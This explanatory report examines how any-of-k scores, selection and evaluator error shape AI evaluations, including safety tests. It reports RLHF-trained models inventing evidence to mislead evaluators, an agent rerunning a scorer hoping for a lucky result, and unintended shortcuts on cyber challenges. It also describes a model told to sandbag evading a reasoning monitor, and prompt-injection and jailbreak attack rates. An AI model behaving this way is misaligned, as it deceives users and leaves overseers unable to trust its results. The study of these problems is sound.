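| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three cases but hardly changed how often the model was right. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

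The evaluators didn't try less hard. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the case.

The model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent after training. Before, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterward, it defended one option throughout and made up more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

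The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find.

Each evaluator judged one output at a time, so the experiment measured false positive rates, not how well people choose from a list. The rates still suggest what would happen with several candidates. Suppose a user reads three wrong programs in turn and keeps the first that looks right. If the verdicts are independent, the user would keep a wrong program 65% of the time at the false positive rate measured before training, and 86% of the time at the rate measured after it.

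A higher false positive rate also lowers the maximum success rate. Suppose the model writes a correct program 20% of the time and users accept 80% of correct programs. As the number of programs grows, pass@k approaches 100%, but an accepted program is correct only 40% of the time at the lower false positive rate and 29% at the higher one.

### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of the effect came from mistakes in the training setup. They had planned to build on the experiment and noticed that each of their copies of the trained reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

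The cause was in the code, which cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before the language model saw it. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, it judged that about 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The reward models saw the question, the options and the argument, but no passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to be right, and the reward models could judge arguments only by how good they sounded.

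Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using Llama 3.1, the full passages and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or prompt as well as on the missing text.

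The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem. Its code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have led the model to write in the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, and they consider the general risk plausible.

Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were intentional, because real evaluators also lack the time to check long sources. This reasonably describes many evaluators, but the paper did not mention the shortened passages and presented the setup as ordinary RLHF. A developer who gives both models the full text should expect a smaller effect, and perhaps none.

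The criticism is weaker against the human results. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the study with evaluators, and nothing in their analysis suggests that the verdicts were recorded wrongly. People accepted more wrong answers when a model had optimized those answers to sound right. Best-of-n selection can create the same situation without any training. If a reward model doesn't have access to the source document, returning the highest-scoring of 100 answers will tend to give the user the most persuasive one.

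### How far experts agree about research plans

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied judges of AI safety research proposals, which have no answer key. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out what questions might have prompted 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship program at Anthropic. The model then wrote 135 new proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

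| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, two researchers agreed about half the time, as they would if they chose at random. Discussion alone did not improve agreement. It was clearly above chance only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers were still strongly confident in their judgments after talking.

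In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time or better information could fix both. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and practicality. In that last group, there may be no single best proposal for a selector to find.

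To build a benchmark with clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also allowed pairs that answered different questions, and used no proposal more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen labels 77% of the time.

That estimate compares scores from researchers who may each have read only one of the two proposals. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The benchmark's builders selected all these pairs because the difference looked large, so neither figure measures how well an expert would choose among ordinary plans for the same project.

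The process also took a lot of expert time. Four researchers each spent about 30 minutes on a set of three proposals, including the discussion, for a total of about two hours. At that rate, a set of eight would take more than five hours.

### AI judges of research plans

Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels 60% of the time, the highest rate among the AI models Baig and colleagues tested. The others scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly better than chance. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A model can therefore get better at producing good candidates without getting noticeably better at recognizing them.

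Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers. The lowest score, about 41% on 92 pairs, could be due to chance, or that model may consistently value something the researchers disliked.

Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest. In a separate test on part of the data, giving it the scoring guide that the researchers had used raised its agreement from 46% to 60%. Examples of past judgments helped some models and hurt others. Those given examples often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

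Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, against the scoring guide's instructions. Their written explanations relied on directness in 42% of cases when both proposals answered the same question and in 5% when the questions differed.

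This second weakness matters for pass@k because all the candidates in a pool answer the same prompt. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. Its overall agreement was 60%, so it agreed on only about four of the 18 pairs with the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' results on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the overall score may well overstate how well a judge can choose among several answers to one request.

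The benchmark might also be too hard. Before any researcher saw the proposals, Opus 4.6 filtered them in several rounds, each time keeping those it rated highest. The remaining proposals may differ mostly in ways that AI judges tend to miss. An unfiltered pool would also include some obviously bad plans that a judge could reject.

Another way to score a judge is to compare its choices with later outcomes. *TastyBench* had models compare pairs of paper summaries and predict which paper would gather citations faster. The models did badly at this too. But the researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of a project's value, so a model that failed to predict them might still recognize good research.

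### From two candidates to eight

A judge's accuracy on pairs overstates how well it will do with a longer list. Suppose exactly one of eight plans is good, and the judge runs a knockout, comparing plans in pairs and keeping each winner for the next round. The good plan has to win three comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and the judge gets each one right with probability a, the good plan wins the knockout with probability a³.

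In the table, pass@k is always 100%, and the baseline for recovery is a random pick.

| Accuracy on pairs | Success, one of two | Recovery | Success, one of eight | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random pick) | 50% | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 21.6% | 10% |
| 77% | 77% | 54% | 45.7% | 38% |

So a judge as accurate as the estimate for experts would still pick a bad plan more than half the time. The result is similar without the knockout. If the judge instead gives each plan one score, with normally distributed noise set to give the same accuracy on pairs, it picks the good plan 20% of the time at 60% accuracy and 40% of the time at 77%.

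These figures treat agreement with an expert's label as accuracy, but the label can be wrong. Suppose one plan really is better and two experts each pick it, independently, with probability q. They agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 77% then means that q is about 87%, and a model that matches such labels 60% of the time picks the better plan about 64% of the time. In the knockout with eight plans, the expert would succeed 65% of the time and the model 26%. But experts with similar training may agree because they share a mistake, and then the agreement rate overstates their accuracy.

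The assumption that only one plan is good matters more. If five of the eight are worth pursuing, a random pick succeeds 62.5% of the time, and even a weak judge should do somewhat better. When the plans are nearly equal in quality, choosing the wrong one does little harm. A poor selector does the most harm when good plans are rare and much better than the rest. This is also when generating more plans raises pass@k the most.

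### Models that judge their own work

A model that both writes and judges may favor its own output. The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that in a November round with newer models, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people.

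If a model judges only candidates it wrote, a general bias toward its own work would raise all their scores about equally and might not affect which one it picks. It would still make the model too likely to accept the winner when every candidate is bad. The bias does more damage when some candidates were written by people, because the model might reject a person's better plan in favor of its own. In the experiment with repaired programs, models were not noticeably worse at catching their own mistakes, but they only had to suggest test inputs, which leaves much less room for taste than judging a research plan.

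Epoch's staff know what they need from a piece of work, so their grades are closer to a real user's decision than a paid evaluator's three-minute verdict. The same is true of the software maintainers who rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests. But these grades and records usually cover only the output that someone submitted or chose. Someone has to keep and grade the rejected candidates too to learn whether a better one was available. A laboratory study with a hidden answer key can do that easily, but the error rates it finds depend heavily on the time limit and the people it recruits.

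### What makes people better selectors

The simplest way to help judges is to give them more time with the source material. QuALITY's answer key came from three to five people per question who read without a time limit, so careful readers could answer questions that hurried evaluators could not. A user choosing among long reports may do better by checking three properly than by skimming twenty.

Wen and colleagues list several ways AI models could help evaluators, such as splitting a task into smaller parts, suggesting test cases, writing critiques, or debating each other in front of the evaluator. As of 2024, most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle errors that mislead people. A critique that points out obvious mistakes saves time, but it may not help evaluators detect a wrong answer that a model has learned to make convincing.

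The student programmers could run the code but were still misled, because they wrote only a few simple tests and the trained model's programs passed them. Better test inputs might have helped a lot, as a single unusual input did in the experiment with repaired programs.

Rewarding the model for actual correctness instead of apparent correctness also helps. When Wen and colleagues did this, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. This method requires an answer key only during training.

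Experts can also decline to choose. In the TASTE data, a team that acted only on judgments held with strong confidence after discussion would have had 68% agreement, or 83% if it also required a gap of at least two points between the scores. But only 19 of the 353 comparisons after discussion met both conditions, so a team that required both would have left most choices undecided.

For the remaining choices, a small trial may be more useful than another opinion. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave each model a fixed research problem. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

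Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline, which is a more demanding comparison than a typical expert's attempt. We can't attribute the contrast with TASTE to feedback alone, because the tasks differ and Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the TASTE results. But a model that runs experiments can discover that its first choice was bad, while a judge reading two proposals has no chance to do so. TasteVal gives the model a research problem, so a good score is not evidence that the model can choose which problem to work on.

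## What any-of-k scores mean in safety evaluations

Safety evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm or might cause harm itself. Many give the model several attempts at a task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. How to interpret the resulting score depends on who chooses among the attempts and the consequences of a wrong choice.

Pass@k is the right measure when someone trying to do harm can easily check each attempt. For example, a person with ten programs can run them all and keep the one that works. A novice following laboratory advice may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, so the selected success rate and the accepted-but-wrong rate matter more. When an AI agent acts on live systems, every attempt takes effect without anyone choosing among them first, and a single failure may be enough to cause the harm.

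### When checking is cheap

Even for someone who can check every attempt, pass@k means little without the number of attempts and the cost of each. If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds 1% of the time, the first success costs $500 on average. At a 0.01% success rate, it costs $50,000 on average. In both cases, pass@k approaches 100% as k grows.

Pass@k assumes that failed attempts do the attacker no harm. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker has a 33% chance of succeeding before being caught (0.05/(0.05 + 0.10)). Pass@k overstates the danger here because it ignores the risk of being caught, but it is accurate for an attacker who can test attempts in private.

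### When every attempt takes effect

A customer-service agent has to handle the same request correctly for one customer after another. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring this kind of work with pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed.

The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a particular request, and the agent must follow the company's rules while looking up and changing records. The grader compares the final database with the only correct outcome and checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Repeated trials use the same request, but the wording of the conversation varies.

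If c of n trials at a task succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over the tasks. With 8 successes in 10 trials, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22.2%, while pass@5 is 100%, because any five of the trials include at least three successes.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed (pass^k) is p^k. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts therefore has only a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts.

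On the shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had been 61% reliable on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have handled some tasks almost every time and others rarely. When success rates differ across tasks, calculating from the average makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high.

Newer models have overtaken GPT-4o, but researchers still use the measure. *CAST* (2026) uses it on τ-bench and on an extension with more varied customers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) considers τ-bench well suited to measuring reliability because errors can build up over a long conversation and the failures resemble real ones.

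The grader can wrongly pass or fail an agent. Yao and colleagues note that an agent may pass a task even if it breaks the rules by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in the benchmark's successor because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

The same calculation applies to harm. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts does so is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a risk of no more than about 1 in 2,000 per attempt. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent is this safe takes about 5,800 test runs without harm.

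The calculation assumes that the risk is the same each time. If an agent always mishandles one rare kind of request and is otherwise safe, the total risk depends on how often such requests come up. A developer can fix that fault more easily than a small risk spread over everything the agent does.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of this kind, in which the model works with email, web browsers and other workplace software. With its usual instructions on when to ask for approval, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At 3.0% per task, the chance of at least one such outcome in 20 tasks would be 46%. The tests were deliberately difficult, so the risk in ordinary use should be lower.

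OpenAI also tests how well its models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attacks. Its pass rate is therefore pass^k for the defending model, or one minus the attacker's pass@k, with k = n.

### How evaluators count attempts

Cyber evaluations count successes in different ways. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. OpenAI reports both any-of-k scores and averages, including results from Irregular, an outside security company. *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's tests, lists average success rates. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, an article about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the number of successes and attempts for one test.

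| Source | Model and test | Attempts per task | Counting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, hard cyber challenges | 75 | Any success | 11 of 12 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench | 4 | Any success | 99.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, ExploitBench | 5 | Progress pooled across attempts | 100% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, CyScenarioBench (run by Irregular) | Several | Any success | 9 of 10 |
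| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, CyScenarioBench (run by Irregular) | Several | Average | 59% |
| *Cybench* | Claude Mythos Preview, security-contest problems | 10 | Average | 100% |
| The Decoder | New version of Claude Mythos, AISI's simulated industrial system | 10 | Number of successes | 3 of 10 |

The two CyScenarioBench rows describe the same experiment. Astra could solve nearly every scenario, but a single attempt failed about 40% of the time. Which score matters more depends on whether someone can retry freely (the 9 of 10) or has only one chance (the 59%).

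Google used between 10 and 200 attempts per challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty. It raised the number for newer models to get a better signal on tasks they rarely solve. With 75 attempts, a challenge the model solves 1% of the time has a 53% chance of counting as solved.

Changing the number of attempts makes models harder to compare, and Google warns that its results are not strictly comparable. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, and the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100, so extra attempts can't explain its lead over that model. But Gemini 3 Pro had longer runs and more tools, which may explain some of the improvement.

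Anthropic ran each Cybench problem 10 or 30 times to measure pass@1 more precisely. A model that succeeded once in 30 trials would score about 3% on that problem, whereas Google's rule would count the problem as solved. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also uses averages, with models completing apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time, compared with just over 10% in early 2024.

The graders are mostly automatic. SRE-Bench has 262 problems about analyzing software without its source code, and each one counts as solved only if a submission meets all six of its objectives. On ExploitBench, a program checks for 16 levels of progress on each of 41 known software flaws. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any attempt reaches the highest level. Otherwise, it gets credit for every level reached in any of its five attempts. If one attempt reaches four levels and another reaches three different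 ones, the model gets credit for seven, even though no single attempt reached all seven.

Biology evaluations rely more on questions. An any-of-k score would mean little for multiple-choice questions, because repeated guessing usually finds the right answer. Google instead shuffles the answer options, asks each question several times and reports the overall share of correct answers.

OpenAI takes a different precaution by counting refusals as correct answers. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, above the 80% threshold that OpenAI had taken from expert answers. Astra exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, and OpenAI applies to it the safeguards for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

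When Google tests AI research ability, it uses an agent's best score only if the agent could have picked out that attempt itself. The tests use five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems from METR, and the agent gets 16 two-hour attempts. On four tasks, the agent can see its own scores, so Google estimates the best score from 16 attempts. On the fifth, the scores are hidden and the agent can't tell which attempt went best, so Google uses the average.

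Even a visible score can mislead if it is noisy. If 16 attempts are equally good and their scores vary randomly along a bell curve, the highest will be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. In one RE-Bench run, Gemini's written reasoning included a plan to rerun the scoring tool in the hope of a lucky result.

### Any-of-k as a cautious estimate

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether a dangerous capability exists at all. Missing one could do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards, which is a good reason to count rare successes. Any-of-k scoring also makes a negative result more convincing, because a model that fails a task 100 times is unlikely to succeed often under the same conditions.

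Google uses the score as an early warning. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, which put it above an alert threshold that calls for closer examination. Google then tested the model on 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. The model solved none of them from start to finish, and Google concluded that it had not reached the capability level the company considers critical.

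As with weak tests of software patches, more attempts make a false success more likely. If a grader wrongly accepts 2% of failed attempts, it has a 78% chance of accepting at least one of 75 failures. Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 challenges by unintended shortcuts. Google's experts read the records, decided that the model could probably have solved both as intended, and kept them in the total.

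An any-of-k score is still not a true upper limit, because someone with a larger budget can make more attempts. A model that solves a task 0.5% of the time will fail all 75 attempts in 69% of evaluations, but over 1,000 attempts it will succeed at least once 99.3% of the time.

A test of prompt injection shows how uncertain such extrapolation can be. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. OpenAI reports that, with 15 attempts per scenario, attackers would succeed against Astra at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 100 independent attempts, the figure for Astra could be anywhere from 8.5% to about 45%. The low end assumes that attacks always succeed within 15 attempts in a few scenarios and never succeed in the rest, while the high end assumes that every scenario has the same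 small risk on each attempt. OpenAI's results for 1 and 10 attempts help show which assumption is closer to the truth.

Longer attempts can matter as much as additional ones. The Decoder reports that in AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while the newest models kept improving well beyond a million tokens. AISI tested the newest models with up to 100 million tokens. A score from a short run can therefore understate what a user could do by letting the model run longer.

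A better selector can also raise the success rate without any change to the model. In the software-repair experiment described earlier, AI critics and comparators closed 78% of the oracle gap. A developer therefore can't assume that a low selected success rate will stay low, because someone may build a checker that helps users find the correct answers the model already produces among many wrong ones.

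Better prompts, further training or new tools might raise pass@k itself, so OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on the model's potential capabilities.

Repeated attempts also give little protection against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model that held back on every attempt would make pass@100 as misleading as pass@1. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. These results don't show that Astra sandbags without being told to. Google looked for sandbagging by Gemini 3 Pro and found none.

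### What a novice gains

Any-of-k scores can greatly overstate the danger from people who can't recognize a correct answer. In biology, checking an answer may take days of laboratory work, so a novice can't simply try everything a model suggests.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave half of them access to several leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other half had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model a sequence of virology work, and could make as many attempts as they liked.

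The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

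Few people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are compatible with no benefit or a substantial one, but probably not with a tenfold increase.

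Poor selection might explain part of the gap between these results and the models' high scores on biology tests. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognize wrong or incomplete answers. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but their requests were correct about as often.

The trial compared people with and without AI, however, and did not measure how often a participant had a correct answer available and chose a wrong one. The novices may also have asked poor questions or lacked the manual skill to follow good advice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that seeing a technique mattered. To measure directly how well people select answers, researchers could give novices and experts the same stored answers, some of them known to be correct,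 and compare their choices.

Outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro on chemical and biological risks provide similar evidence. Google reports that the testers expected it to save time for technically trained users, but to give less trained users minimal and sometimes negative help. The testers attributed this to a lack of detail and novelty, not to poor selection. Trained users can also check answers better, so a score that assumes perfect selection should be closer to what they could achieve.

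Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and newer models and tools may make fewer mistakes or help novices catch them. The trial also provided a laboratory and materials, so it didn't measure how hard these would be for a novice working alone to obtain.

### Claims that AI is useful

Counting rare successes is a cautious way to assess whether a model could do harm, but a developer who uses the same count to show that a model is useful overstates how useful it is.

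Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. That statement would be true if the model succeeded once on each, after any number of attempts. One success matters for security because an attacker may need only one flaw. It is weaker evidence of how much the model helps defenders, who also need to know how many false reports they must read and how quickly they can fix the real flaws. When Anthropic published the result, over 99% of the flaws found were still unpatched.

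Suppose a model produces 500 reports and 25 describe real flaws. If each report takes an hour to check, the maintainers spend 20 hours for every flaw they confirm. A working demonstration for each report would save most of that time. Defenders also need to find as many of the flaws as they can. If a program has 20 flaws and the model finds each one with an independent probability of 90%, it finds all 20 only 12% of the time.

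The same applies to AI systems that do safety research. A model that writes 50 research plans may well produce an excellent one, but the AI judges in the TASTE experiment could not reliably pick the plans experts preferred.

Benchmarks can hide this problem by giving the agent information that a researcher wouldn't have. OpenAI's revised MLE-Bench, a set of 72 machine-learning problems, lets an agent submit up to three solutions and see how each scores on the test data. This suits a contest with a public leaderboard. A new research problem may have no such score, so the agent has to judge its own work.

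### Which figures to report together

Most published advice is about matching the measure to the use. Anthropic recommends pass^k where users need consistency, but notes that developers of coding tools often care most about the first attempt, which pass@1 measures. Brooker prefers pass^k for jobs with several steps, because users are satisfied only if every step works.

Evaluations should also report cost alongside the score. *AI Agents That Matter* argues for controlling for cost because simple baselines can outperform complex agents. For SRE-Bench, OpenAI reports pass@1 and pass@4 together, and counts the tokens from all four attempts in the cost of pass@4. If the intended user can't check the attempts, an evaluation should also report the selected success rate and the accepted-but-wrong rate for a named selector.

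Readers can calculate the measure they need if a report gives the number of attempts and successes for each task. For example, AISI reported 3 successes in 10 attempts, which gives estimates of 30% for pass@1, 71% for pass@3 and 100% for pass@10. The estimate for pass^3, the chance that three attempts all succeed, is less than 1%.
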